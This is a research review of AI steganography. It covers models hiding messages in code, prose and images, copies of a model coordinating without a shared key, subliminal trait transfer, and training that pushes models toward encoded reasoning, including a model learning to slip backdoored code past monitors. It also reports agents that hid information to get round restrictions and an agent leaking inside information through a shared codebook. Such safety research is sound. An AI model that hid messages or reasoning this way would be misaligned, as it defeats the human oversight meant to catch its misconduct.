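The system recovers bits more reliably from variable names than from constructs. It recovered 91% of individual bits using only names and 74% using only constructs, where guessing would get 50%. Using both, it recovered 97%. However, the new names can be strange. In one of the paper's examples, a counter called `pos` becomes `circular`, which would puzzle anyone who read the function closely. Yang and colleagues say that marked code should ideally be indistinguishable from the original, but that they found this too ambitious for source code.

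The receiver got all four bits right for 75% to 95% of functions, depending on the programming language and the type of network. Random guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong messages, each function conveyed between 2.2 and 3.5 bits. The functions averaged about 50 lines, so the rate is very roughly one bit per 15 to 20 lines. Accuracy fell when the researchers tried longer messages, of up to eight bits.

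On three sets of functions in C++, Java and JavaScript, about 98% of the functions marked by SrcMarker passed their tests. The adapted version of AWT broke every function it marked. CALS, a second method borrowed from prose, replaces words one at a time using a language model. Between 68% and 77% of the functions it marked passed, although it hid only about a third as many bits as SrcMarker in tests on similar code.

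Yang and colleagues split a longer identifier into four-bit pieces and put one in each function. With 40 functions, this gives 160 bits before accounting for errors, and a project can have hundreds of functions. A sender who controls a whole project can therefore hide much more than one who can write only a single function.

SrcMarker's trained networks take the place of a conventional key. The researchers trained a second copy with the same design and data but different random starting values. The original receiver decoded 43% to 50% of the bits in the second copy's messages correctly, no better than guessing. A monitor who knew exactly how the system worked but didn't have the networks would presumably have the same trouble.

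Guan and colleagues embed the message as the model writes. At each step, their software raises the scores of certain tokens, which the message determines. To read the message, the receiver tries every possible message and picks the one whose favoured tokens appear most often. A second, smaller network predicts what type of token the grammar needs next, such as a keyword or a bracket, and raises the scores of tokens of that type.

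The researchers tested three open models with 7 billion parameters each, on 100 functions in each of five languages. The models wrote 200 tokens per function. Messages could be up to 20 bits long, which allows about a million possible messages, so guessing would almost never work. On average, the receiver found the right message about 95% of the time. However, the researchers set the message to 2024, so the tests don't show whether other messages would do equally well.

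A more serious gap is that they didn't run the code. They measured its quality with CodeBLEU, which scores how closely code resembles a reference version, and found that the grammar network halved the loss in quality. They left out HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of programming tasks with tests, because the solutions are generally too short to hold a watermark. This means the small, self-contained functions that are easiest to test also have the least room for a message.

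| System | Bits carried | Whole message recovered | Effect on the program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SrcMarker, by Yang and colleagues | 4 per function | 75–95% | About 98% of functions passed their tests |
| CodeIP, by Guan and colleagues | Up to 20 per 200 tokens | 86–100%, depending on model and language | Not tested by running the code |

Newer systems do not hide much more data than earlier ones. The 2026 watermark by Choi and colleagues puts 24 bits in a Python program, the same order of magnitude as CodeIP.

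These figures are only a rough guide to how much secret information code can carry. The designers used some of the capacity to make the watermark survive editing, which makes the figures too low, but a watermark doesn't have to escape notice, which makes them too high. The bonus in CodeIP makes some tokens more common than they would otherwise be, which perfect security rules out. Keyed sampling would avoid this, but would probably need longer programs to carry the same message.

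### When the model does the encoding

Without outside software, a model has to handle the message, the encoding rule and the visible task at once. Karpov tested this with the counting task described earlier, in which a model answers an everyday question in prose and hides a series of digits in the first letters of its sentences. The version of the paper Karpov presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 34 models (up from 28) from the Claude, GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families. It reports more than 10,000 trials, each with 4 to 50 digits to hide.

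The digits formed a regular sequence of numbers, such as 12, 15, 18, 21. The model received both the sequence and a table assigning a letter to each digit, so it did not have to work anything out.

| Digits to hide | Model | Numbers correct | Whole sequence correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 54% |
| 4 | Grok Code Fast | 76% | 37% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 75% | 24% |
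| 8 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 54% |
| 8 | Grok Code Fast | 65% | 23% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 65% | 35% |
| 16 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 0% |
| 16 | Grok Code Fast | 36% | 4% |
| 16 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 24% | 0% |

These were the best performers, and many of the other models scored close to zero at every length. In the paper's figures, Grok Code Fast got the whole sequence right in 4% of trials at 16 digits and 1% at 26, although Karpov writes that no model did so at 16 digits or more.

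Claude Opus 4.5's two scores at four digits, an average of 92% and a stricter score of 54%, are hard to reconcile. Four digits make at most four numbers, so a trial with any mistake can score at most 75%. If 46% of trials had a mistake, the average could be no higher than about 88%. Texts with the wrong number of sentences, which Karpov lists as a separate type of error, probably also counted as failures under the stricter score. A receiver who knew how many digits to expect could have ignored an extra sentence at the end, so 54% may understate how often the receiver would have recovered the message.

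Length was only part of the difficulty. When every number had just one digit, Claude Opus 4.5 got the whole sequence right in 77% of trials with four digits and in all trials with eight. Karpov concludes that the main difficulty is spelling out numbers with several digits. However, a rising, evenly spaced sequence of eight single digits can only be 0 to 7, 1 to 8 or 2 to 9. The perfect score is evidence that the model can start eight sentences with eight prescribed letters, but a receiver who knew what kind of sequence to expect would learn at most 1.6 bits. Sequences of more than ten digits must contain longer numbers, so the sharp fall after eight digits is partly due to a change in the type of message.

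The counting task tested only the sender. A program that had the letter table scored the trials, so a trial could succeed without a second model reading the sequence. The results of Tailor and colleagues showed that the receiver can easily be the weak point.

Newer models did better than older ones in the same family. Averaged over all lengths, the share of correct numbers rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5. Refusals interrupted this trend in the GPT family, where GPT-5.2 refused in about 55% of its trials.

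In the later version, Karpov used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor and showed it the question and the answer but not the encoding rule. For the three strong models in this comparison, the monitor missed at least 88% of the texts in every group, and about 99% of those where Claude Opus 4.5 hid single digits. Detection would have been much easier for a monitor told to check the first letters of sentences, because they all came from a set of ten.

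Karpov also compared several other places to put the digits. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini made no mistakes when encoding digits in the first letters of sentences, although each test had only five samples. They may well be better at this than the models in the table. But every model failed to encode digits in the spacing between words or in invisible characters, with an average match of less than 10%. Software can easily make these changes, so an agent that can write and run programs might not have this weakness, but Karpov didn't test such agents.

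### Hiding the working as well as the answer

Hidden reasoning requires the model to work something out and encode its steps in the same text. The earlier version of Karpov's paper reported no successes in 83 trials. The later version used a larger and more careful test, with long sums, mixed arithmetic, linear equations and mazes. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

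Karpov adjusted the difficulty for each model, aiming for problems that it could usually solve with visible working but usually not without it. Karpov then gave each model 50 problems of each type, but left out the mazes for the two larger Claude models because no suitable difficulty existed. An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor missed the encoding, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered directly and when it wrote 400 full stops before answering. The full stops give a model extra computation but nowhere to record any steps.

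The success rate was 11% or less for every combination of model and problem type, and zero for most. Models generally either solved the hidden problem but got caught by the monitor, often because they wrote out their working, or escaped the monitor without solving the problem. Others refused, or wrote something that looked like a code but didn't decode to anything. Removing the table that matched digits to letters made no real difference, so memorising the table wasn't the obstacle.

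Every model solved more problems with full stops than with hidden reasoning. Among problems that GPT-5.4-mini solved by only one of the two methods, it solved 14 with full stops and 11 with hidden reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.6, the counts were 128 and 0, respectively.

That last result looks unreliable. Opus 4.6 had only 150 problems in this test, and Karpov had chosen them because the model failed them without written working. It would be remarkable if a row of full stops let it solve 128 of them. When Karpov repeated the test without the letter table, on 100 problems of two of the same types, the full stops did better on only 5. Perhaps the model sometimes wrote out its working despite the instructions. Hidden reasoning still did badly in both runs, but this doubt about the full stops weakens the comparison.

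A bigger reservation is that the first letters of sentences may give a model too little room to reason. At the difficulty set for Opus 4.6, each long sum had 25 numbers of three or four digits. Writing every running total would take around 100 digits, and so around 100 sentences, in reply to a casual question. Even a person who understood the encoding perfectly would fail. The experiment is good evidence that current models can't reason through this channel when asked to, but much weaker evidence about channels with more room or models trained to hide their steps.

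Training seems to help when the model only has to pass on a message. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to pass on 32-bit secrets in prose. The models did so with 87% accuracy, or more than 97% when a majority vote combined three outputs.

Karpov's results are missing some important models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to encode even a simple message, so its ability could not be measured. Karpov left out Google's Gemini models because their private reasoning can't be reliably switched off. The newest GPT model in the hidden-reasoning test was GPT-5.4, and models released since then are untested. The Claude Opus scores rose steadily, so the counting results may not hold for the latest models.

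### Which of these results come from programs

Only the watermark tests in this group used programs, and software did the encoding in those tests. The experiments on keyed sampling used prose, speech and images, while Norelli and Bronstein, Karpov, and Meier and colleagues all used prose. Grok Code Fast hid digits in answers to everyday questions, not in code.

We therefore don't know how well a language model can follow an agreed scheme while writing a program that has to work. It might do worse than in the prose tests, because a program offers fewer free choices and a mistake may stop the program from running. It might also do better, because choosing between two equivalent forms, such as `age >= 18` and `18 <= age`, takes less planning than finding a natural sentence that starts with a particular letter.

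## Tests in which nothing was agreed in advance

Two models that share neither a key nor an encoding rule can still pass a hidden message if the receiver guesses how the sender hid it. According to *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024), the two must settle on the same set of possible messages and on matching methods of encoding and decoding. They can do this without communicating beforehand if each can work out what the other will choose.

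One way to coordinate without agreeing on anything in advance is to pick the most obvious scheme. Economists call such a choice a focal point, or Schelling point. For example, two people who have to name the same number without talking are more likely to succeed with 1 or 100 than with 6,083.

Another way depends on the models being copies of each other. Copies have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds, so they are likely to default to the same scheme. It might even be a scheme that no other model would use, in which case the weights would act as a key without one having been exchanged.

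The receiver doesn't have to guess right the first time. In the `is_adult` example, a receiver who doesn't know which form stands for 1 learns nothing from a single comparison. But if a program has 40 comparisons that spell out eight letters, the receiver can try both rules and keep the one that produces a word, because the wrong rule will almost always produce gibberish. A monitor can do the same. Guessing only works if the payload is recognisable, so it is much easier to pass on a sentence this way than a random password.

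### Early tests with GPT-4

Motwani and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They told it that it was communicating with a copy of itself, and had the sender and receiver each choose an encoding scheme. The two chose the same simple scheme 56% of the time and the same complex scheme, with several steps, 16% of the time. When they had to write Python code for encoding and decoding, their choices matched about 22% of the time.

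The 56% and 16% come from tests at a temperature of 1, which lets a model's answers vary. At a temperature of zero, where the same prompt should nearly always get the same answer, the rates were 40% and 20%. Identical copies did not always agree even at that setting, evidently because the sender and the receiver had differently worded instructions.

Agreeing on a scheme also doesn't mean that the message is hidden. In the paper's sample answers, the sender picks a form of AES, a standard encryption method, and the receiver picks a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The receiver could not have decoded the sender's message, and a monitor would have noticed the scrambled output of either method. The Python figure measures only whether the copies wrote matching code, so it isn't evidence of whether they can hide a message in a program.

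GPT-4 also made mistakes when it carried out a scheme. It encoded and decoded text correctly 92% of the time with Base64, but only 54% of the time with a Caesar cipher. In tests with a monitor, GPT-4 models coordinated through hidden messages in ordinary text about 26% of the time.

In one case study, a GPT-4 agent had inside information about a company and instructions not to share it. It refused to give a user advice based on that information unless the two shared knowledge that the monitor seemed to lack. The agent could then use that knowledge as a codebook, in place of a key agreed in advance, and pass on the advice in harmless-looking prose. Motwani and colleagues present this as a qualitative example, so it doesn't show how often a model would behave this way.

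### Fable's pictures

By October 2026, models were much better at this. Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026), in *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 draw a picture to hide each of 50 short messages. The model drew the pictures as SVG files, which describe an image in code, with an entry for each shape that gives its position, size, colour and so on.

The researchers let the model choose the method and reason at maximum effort. They then showed a new session of Fable a screenshot of each picture, without the SVG code, and asked whether the picture contained a message and, if so, what the message was.

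Fable used five types of encoding, all of which gave each letter its own visual element. In 33 of the 50 pictures, it drew a row of similar objects whose heights stood for letters. Of these, 23 were city skylines at night, in which each building stood for a letter and the moon and stars were only decoration. Other pictures used the tilt or colour of objects. In one picture, 40 of the stars spelled out "The monster acts on the moonshine module".

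Dellinger (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* that Fable recovered 39 of the 50 messages (78%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44 (88%). This is only weak evidence that Astra is the better reader. Even if Astra read every picture that Fable read and five more, a split that one-sided would happen by chance about one time in 16.

Fable's habit of using heights can explain only part of its success as a receiver. If the receiver had assumed one type of encoding for each picture, choosing each type as often as Fable does as sender, the two would both have chosen heights in 0.66 × 0.66 ≈ 44% of cases. Across all five types, their choices would have matched about half the time. The actual receivers, which could use Python, did better, presumably because they could measure the objects, try several readings and stop when one made sense.

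Astra's score supports this explanation. When Astra had to hide messages itself, it tended to use other methods, such as Morse code and acrostics (messages spelled out by first letters). It still read Fable's pictures at least about as well as Fable did.

If each star in the pictures can stand for any of 26 letters or a space, it carries up to log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, so 40 stars carry up to 190 bits. The true figure is lower because English is predictable, but it is probably still well above the 24 bits that Choi and colleagues' watermark puts in a Python program. Fable had an easier cover, though, because a star can go almost anywhere in the sky.

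It is also debatable whether the code was the cover. In `is_adult`, the payload is in the source, and running the program doesn't reveal it. In Fable's files, the payload is in the picture that the code draws, so a screenshot was enough to read it. The experiment is good evidence that a model can write code whose output carries a message, but much weaker evidence that it can hide one in the source.

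Kezin and colleagues used pictures, and the copies of GPT-4 that had to agree on a scheme had no cover content in which to hide a message. Neither experiment answers the important question of whether a model could devise its own way to hide a message in an ordinary program, JSON file or configuration file, and whether another model could then find it.

### What a monitor could read

The receivers knew to look for a message, but a monitor may not. Dellinger mentions an X user who needed quite leading prompts to get Fable 5.1 and Astra to find the message in the stars. A monitor that only checks whether a picture is offensive or broken could easily miss the message.

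A monitor that always looks for hidden messages should do about as well as the receivers, which had no key and hadn't been told the encoding. Astra comes from a different company than Fable, so it had no special insight into how Fable would hide a message. If Astra can read 88% of the messages, a monitor that runs on Astra with the same tools presumably can too. But it would have to make the same effort on every picture, including those with nothing hidden in them.

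Dellinger mentions no monitor and no clean pictures, meaning ones without a hidden sentence, for comparison. Lucky guesses probably didn't inflate the recovery scores, because a reader is unlikely to guess the right sentence from a skyline that doesn't contain it. But without clean pictures, we can't tell how often a monitor would raise a false alarm.

Clean pictures could also show whether Fable's covers are unusual. A monitor could start by checking night skylines if the model rarely draws them when it has nothing to hide. If the model often draws them anyway, the choice of scene wouldn't help, and the monitor would have to look at the heights of the buildings.

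Images are a realistic place to look for hidden information. Dellinger connects the experiment to the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents encoded information in images to get around their restrictions.

### Whether copies understand each other better

A capable monitor can probably decode a message hidden with an obvious scheme. Copies of a model would be harder to monitor if they could understand each other in ways that other models could not. In 2025, researchers tested whether copies can do this by comparing how well a model decoded its own messages with how well other models did.

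In one version, the sender and the receiver both had a secret list of numbers to use as a key, but they had not agreed on a method. The sender chose how to encode a short message, and the receiver had to work out the encoding. OpenAI's o3-mini was particularly good at encoding, but DeepSeek and Gemini models decoded its messages as well as o3-mini did, so o3-mini gained no advantage from having the same weights as the sender.

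In another version, the models also had to come up with the key. The sender chose a word from a given category, and the receiver had to guess it. The receiver had some advantage if it was the same model as the sender. GPT-4.1 could decode half of the messages it had encoded correctly, and other models did less well.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on phrases that all mentioned one particular word from that category. This made the model more likely to choose that word as its key, and no other model could decode its messages. Because the researchers created the shared preference through training, this is closer to giving two models a key than to two models finding one by themselves. A monitor might be able to find the word from the training data, but would have a much harder time if it saw only the messages.

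These tests measured whether a receiver could decode a message that the sender did not have to disguise. In another test, o3-mini had to hide a short message in harmless-looking prose while a different model acted as the monitor. o3-mini always tried to hide something, but its methods were often very basic, such as an acrostic. It often ignored the key, so a receiver without it was at no disadvantage.

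The sender also made many simple calculation errors, because it had to encode the message without running any code. Decoding went wrong much less often. The researchers suggest that this is partly because a correctly decoded message is readable text, which is easier for a model to produce than scrambled characters. An agent with a programming tool could avoid the calculation errors, so the results for o3-mini probably understate what current agents could do.

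### Traits that pass through training data

Having the same weights matters much more in subliminal learning, in which one model influences another through training data. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. Their experiment begins with a teacher, a model instructed to have some trait, such as a love of owls. The teacher continues short lists of numbers, and the researchers discard any answer containing anything but numbers in the requested format.

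They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student starts out as the same model as the teacher but is never given the instruction about owls. After training, it often names the owl as its favourite animal, and it may also bring up owls in answers to everyday questions.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. A common method called LoRA leaves the model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small adapter, whose size depends on its rank. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on about 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. With the smallest possible adapter, of rank 1, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. When the researchers trained all of the student's weights instead, it did so 3% of the time.

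These results are best cases, because Feng and colleagues chose the training step size that produced the strongest effect for each method. The effect can also disappear if the test differs slightly from the training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a teacher model that favored wolves. The student models were trained with a standard opening instruction that named the model and its developer.

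| Experiment | Student | Answers naming the animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues, cat | All weights trained | 3% |
| Feng and colleagues, cat | Rank-1 adapter | 87% |
| Nief and colleagues, wolf | Before training | 8.9% |
| Nief and colleagues, wolf | Rank-32 adapter, same opening instruction in the test | 50.4% |
| Nief and colleagues, wolf | Rank-32 adapter, no opening instruction in the test | 12.9% |

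Nief and colleagues also found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA, strongest at a medium rank. Feng and colleagues dispute this conclusion. When they adjusted the training step size for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as the rank rose.

Penalising large changes to the adapter or adding more lists also strengthened the effect without changing the rank. This is good evidence that LoRA isn't the whole explanation. Training all of the weights could still pass on the trait, but it required far more data.

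The results also depend on how researchers question the student. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", the model's own name, when asked for their favourite animal in one word. The same students mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for something unrelated, such as a short story. A test that used only the direct question could miss most of the effect.

### Why nobody sent this message

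Subliminal learning resembles steganography because information passes through data that looks ordinary. But the teacher is not instructed to send the student a message, and there is no sign that it chooses numbers to encode one. The instruction to love owls slightly changes the probability of everything the teacher writes, including the numbers. One explanation, which Feng and colleagues attribute to Zur and colleagues, is that some tokens are entangled, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain unrelated tokens more likely.

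Training changes the student's weights to make it more likely to write the teacher's numbers. Because the student started with the same weights as the teacher, that change may also make it more likely to say "owl", without the student decoding any message. Researchers still disagree about the details, but none of the main explanations requires the teacher to intend to communicate.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes tests in which researchers replaced the teacher's lists with artificial ones. They drew the new numbers at random, matching how often the teacher used each one. In three versions of the small model Pythia-160M, the artificial lists kept between 40% and 92% of the effect.

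In the case with the highest percentage, students scored 0.671 for the trait after training on the real lists, 0.617 on the artificial lists and 0.025 on control lists. The share of the effect that remained was therefore:

(0.617 − 0.025) / (0.671 − 0.025) ≈ 92%

This would have destroyed a message encoded in the order of the numbers. At least in that case, most of the trait was encoded in how often the teacher used each number.

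Nief and colleagues warn that someone could still exploit the effect on purpose by giving a teacher a trait and publishing its output as training data. This would send information extremely slowly. If the trait were one of 16 equally likely animals and the student always acquired the right one, all 25,800 lists together would convey 4 bits.

However, the number of bits transmitted is a poor measure of how much harm a trait could do. Hughes (2026) reported in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that models can learn violent tendencies from each other even when the training data contains no reference to violence.

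### Code, filters and different base models

Traits can pass through code as well as numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduces a result by Cloud and colleagues in which the teacher writes code. Code is harder to filter than numbers because programs contain ordinary words in their names, comments and text strings. The student still acquired the trait after the researchers removed every sample containing the word "cat" and used GPT-5.4-nano to look for subtler references.

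*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) shows roughly how much a filter of this kind removes. Nine teachers, each with a different favourite animal, wrote 11,400 code samples each. A format check and a GPT-4.1 judge together removed about 3% of the pegasus teacher's samples and about 11% of the cat teacher's. The figure for cats may be higher partly because `cat` is also a common programming command.

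Filtering out samples that refer to the trait may not stop subliminal learning, because the remaining samples may still reflect the teacher's habits. This is mainly a problem for a developer that trains a model on code written by another model. The student in these experiments acquired the trait through training, so the results are not evidence that an agent would pick up a trait just by reading another agent's program.

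Passing on a skill seems harder than passing on a preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher on a numerical task, had it continue lists of words, and removed any continuation that contained digits or words from the task's instructions. A student learned the skill from 250,000 of these continuations and 10,000 answers to ordinary prompts when trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, but not when trained on the text alone. Someone with only a teacher's finished output would not normally have those probabilities.

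A more reliable defence is to use a student whose base model (the model before fine-tuning) differs from the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different base models, but it was weak. These results fit the explanation that the same change to the weights affects both the numbers and the trait, since the two would probably not be linked in the same way in a model with different weights.

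A related effect, phantom transfer, can pass more easily between different base models. The teacher answers ordinary questions in prose, and researchers remove any answer that seems to reveal the teacher's preference. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work in which the remaining answers still contained subtle traces of the preference, and people and language models could often identify the preference by reading them.

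## Whether hiding arises under training pressure

Under training pressure, a model can raise its score by hiding information, whereas in subliminal learning nothing rewards the teacher for passing on its trait.

Experiments differ in how directly they reward hiding information. Some reward the model for getting a message past a monitor. Others reward a correct answer that the model can reach more easily by hiding its working. The least direct ones only penalise certain words in the model's reasoning. These are the most relevant to accidental hiding, since a developer might penalise words for ordinary reasons.

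### Rewarding a hidden message

In one of the most direct tests, Schulz and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, to record a short series of values in the formatting of a prose answer to a maths question. The prompt described the encoding scheme. The main reward was the share of values that a program could decode, reduced in proportion to how suspicious a monitor rated the text. In this run, the model became nearly perfect at the task within about 100 training steps.

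The researchers also let the model design its own scheme. A fresh copy of the model saw only the output and a description of the scheme, and the reward depended on how many values that copy recovered. The model learned this quickly too. Because the second copy was given a description, the run doesn't show that the two copies could have settled on a scheme without one.

A model can also improve through feedback without any change to its weights. In *Scales of AI Covert Communication*, an MIT course project, Ding, Engels and Yang gave Gemini 2.0 Flash five roles: sender, receiver, monitor, judge and strategist. The strategist suggested a way to hide a payload in a prose summary of *Moby-Dick*, received feedback on how well it worked, and tried again. The score was the judge's mark from 1 to 10, minus 1 if the monitor flagged the summary.

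With a one-bit payload, the success rate was 91%, compared with 50% for guessing. This rate conveys about 0.56 bits per summary. Schemes based on word or letter frequencies did worse than other kinds, apparently because the models often miscounted. Success also fell steadily as the payload grew. Ding and colleagues suggest that a sender could avoid this decline by repeating a one-bit scheme, but at 91% per bit, all eight bits of a character would arrive intact only about 47% of the time.

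The penalty for getting caught was also small. A strategist that ignored the monitor would lose one point out of ten, the same as for a slightly worse summary. So the experiment is better evidence that feedback helps a model find a readable scheme than an inconspicuous one.

In another of their tests, the sender and receiver shared a secret number but had no agreed method of using it, and after each attempt they learned only whether the message had got through. Over 20 rounds, the success rate of two copies of Gemini rose from 40% to 95% without Python and from 55% to 95% with it. A guess would have been right about 3% of the time. Without Python, pairs of one Gemini and one Llama model did worse than pairs of the same model.

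The messages in that test were visibly encrypted, so a monitor would have noticed them immediately. But two agents that work together for a long time may get this kind of feedback, because each can see whether the other acted on its messages.

### Rewarding an answer that hiding helps

Hidden reasoning is harder to teach than hidden messaging. The same Qwen model reached only 69% accuracy at it, though this result depends heavily on the visible task used as cover. Schulz and colleagues repeated the training with a task whose visible answer listed several ways of packing weighted items. Which packings the model tries matters little, so it could use those choices to record its progress on a second, hidden problem.

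| Visible answer | What earned the main reward | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths solution, values given in the prompt | Each value encoded | Qwen, 35 billion parameters | Nearly perfect in about 100 steps |
| Maths solution, values to be calculated | Each value encoded | Qwen, 35 billion | 69% after 760 steps |
| List of packings, values to be calculated | Each value encoded | Qwen, 35 billion | 100% in about 20 steps |
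| List of packings, values to be calculated | Only the final hidden answer | Qwen, 35 billion | No better than chance |
| List of packings, values to be calculated | Only the final hidden answer | Qwen, 397 billion | 100% by step 30 |

The two runs that rewarded only the final answer are closest to ordinary training, where a developer usually scores the result. The smaller model never learned to improve its answers by keeping a hidden record. The larger one did, and its encoding became perfect even though the reward did not score the encoding itself. The prompt had already described an encoding scheme, so the model did not have to invent one.

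A model could work out all the values internally before writing them down, in which case the encoded record would be a message rather than part of its reasoning. To test this, the researchers changed one value in the models' own encoded records and let them continue. After the first three or four positions, no successful model returned to the correct values. Most carried the error forward, and the others lost track. This is good evidence that the models were reading their records, although an altered record is also unfamiliar input and might confuse a model for other reasons.

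Schulz and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the packing task is easier because the model has less to do at once. In a maths solution, the model has to read back its last value, update it, encode the result and continue the solution sensibly, all in the same few tokens. If the choice of packing is arbitrary, the model mostly avoids the last of these tasks. If this explanation is right, code would be a worrying place to hide information, since many choices in a program are also arbitrary. Those choices would be less convenient than packings, though, because a programmer who picks a variable name has to keep using it.

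### A training run on code

All the results so far come from prose, but a 2025 experiment involved code. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, to solve programming contest problems with code that passed the tests and also contained a subtle backdoor. One monitor read the model's reasoning, and another read the finished program with its comments removed, so that the model couldn't use them to explain the backdoor away.

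The model learned to evade either monitor when it faced only one. It got past the monitor that read its reasoning by arguing that an obvious backdoor was harmless, and past the monitor that read its code by writing more sophisticated backdoors. When it faced both, it could not use its reasoning to write better backdoors without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning. Preliminary tests on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave similar results.

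The monitor can see a backdoor that the model argues is harmless, so persuading the monitor to accept it isn't steganography. Even training that deliberately rewarded evasion therefore did not produce hidden reasoning here. However, the monitors were given much of the text that told the model to misbehave, which made detection easier. A real monitor would normally have only general instructions about what to look for. A backdoor is also fairly definite, so it is easier to catch than a model quietly doing worse work than it could.

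Of these training experiments, only this one had the model write programs, and it had to hide a backdoor. None of them trained a sender to put a payload in working code for a second model to read. That experiment would be fairly easy to set up, because the code's tests already provide a reward for working code and a program can score the payload.

### Penalising visible reasoning

A developer might penalise any mention of cheating in a model's reasoning, hoping that the model will also stop cheating. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training penalises words that a model needs. "Chain of thought" means the intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers, and "process supervision" means scoring those steps as well as the answer.

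In one task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to keep track of a coin through a series of flips. It earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. A simple word filter then counted the banned words in its reasoning, starting with "Heads" and "Tails". For n banned words, the penalty was:

1 − e^(−0.075n)

A correct solution with eight banned words would lose about 0.45 points and score 0.55. A model that stopped tracking the coin and wrote filler would be right half the time, so it would also average (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. But a model that tracked the coin using words that weren't banned would score nearly 1. Using a code is therefore by far the best strategy, even though the reward doesn't explicitly call for one.

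In the successful run, the model learned to write "R" and "L" for the two sides of the coin. Earlier runs produced other pairs of letters. To check that the model relied on "R" and "L", Skaf and colleagues wrote the opening of its reasoning themselves, including one of the two letters for the first flip. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%. It stayed at 98% when they supplied the same opening without a letter.

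If the supplied letter is right for half of the problems, a model that always answers with that letter should score about 50%. An accuracy of 55% is therefore consistent with copying the letter and doesn't necessarily mean the model is guessing at random.

A second task involved multiplication. When the filter penalised the asterisk, the model wrote "times" instead. When the researchers banned "times" and several other words, it used a dot, and when they banned about 70 alternatives, it found a character that looks almost the same as an asterisk. This shows how little a word filter achieves, but it is weak evidence of hidden information, because the numbers stayed visible and anyone reading the calculation would understand it.

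### Names that training had not penalised

The third task tested whether a model could extend its substitutions to new words. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what characters in a story knew or believed, and lost points for writing certain names in its reasoning. The researchers then tested it on stories with names it had never seen in training.

Almost as soon as the penalties began, the model started replacing both the old and the new names with initials, nicknames, Chinese characters or general nouns. Its score on the questions fell as the names disappeared but later recovered, which Skaf and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned to encode the names.

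That conclusion is less secure than the one about the coin. The researchers labelled the substitutions by hand, and they did not repeat the test in which they supplied part of the reasoning. The model could also answer many of the questions before training, so a steady score doesn't prove that it needed the substitutes. Some examples look more like confusion than encoding. In one, the model treated a name in the question as a typo and replaced it with another character's name.

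The prompt can also accidentally suggest a way past the filter. In early runs, the instructions asked for the final answer in lower case, and the model began writing names in lower case too, which got them past the filter. Skaf and colleagues removed these instructions from later prompts. Checking for such hints in similar tests would help researchers avoid wrongly concluding that a model invented its own method.

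Whether any of this counts as steganography depends on the monitor. Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic if a given monitor cannot detect it and the model can't solve the task without it. The coin-flip reasoning qualifies because their filter couldn't detect "R" and "L". But a person would immediately see that the letters stood for something, and could probably work out what. Schulz and colleagues therefore class the result as encoded reasoning that isn't disguised as innocent text, and on the definition used here it is closer to an open cipher.

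Hiding is only one of several ways a model can escape a penalty. Skaf and colleagues had to subtract 2 points from very short coin-flip answers to stop the model from dropping its reasoning. In early versions of the story task, the model wrote random words that contained no names and made no attempt to answer. It also often moved its reasoning outside the section that the filter checked.

Anwar and colleagues ran into similar problems when they trained another 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on coin flips. They wanted it to use two different codewords for each side of the coin, but it needed a special reward to learn both. They then added a penalty for using too many codewords. The reward now determined much of the encoding scheme, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would arise by accident.

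### Pressure that nobody intended

Developers have sometimes applied this kind of pressure by mistake. OpenAI, for example, accidentally scored models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), during reinforcement learning (RL). It investigated and concluded that the training was unlikely to have substantially affected how well monitors could use the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts this conclusion and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

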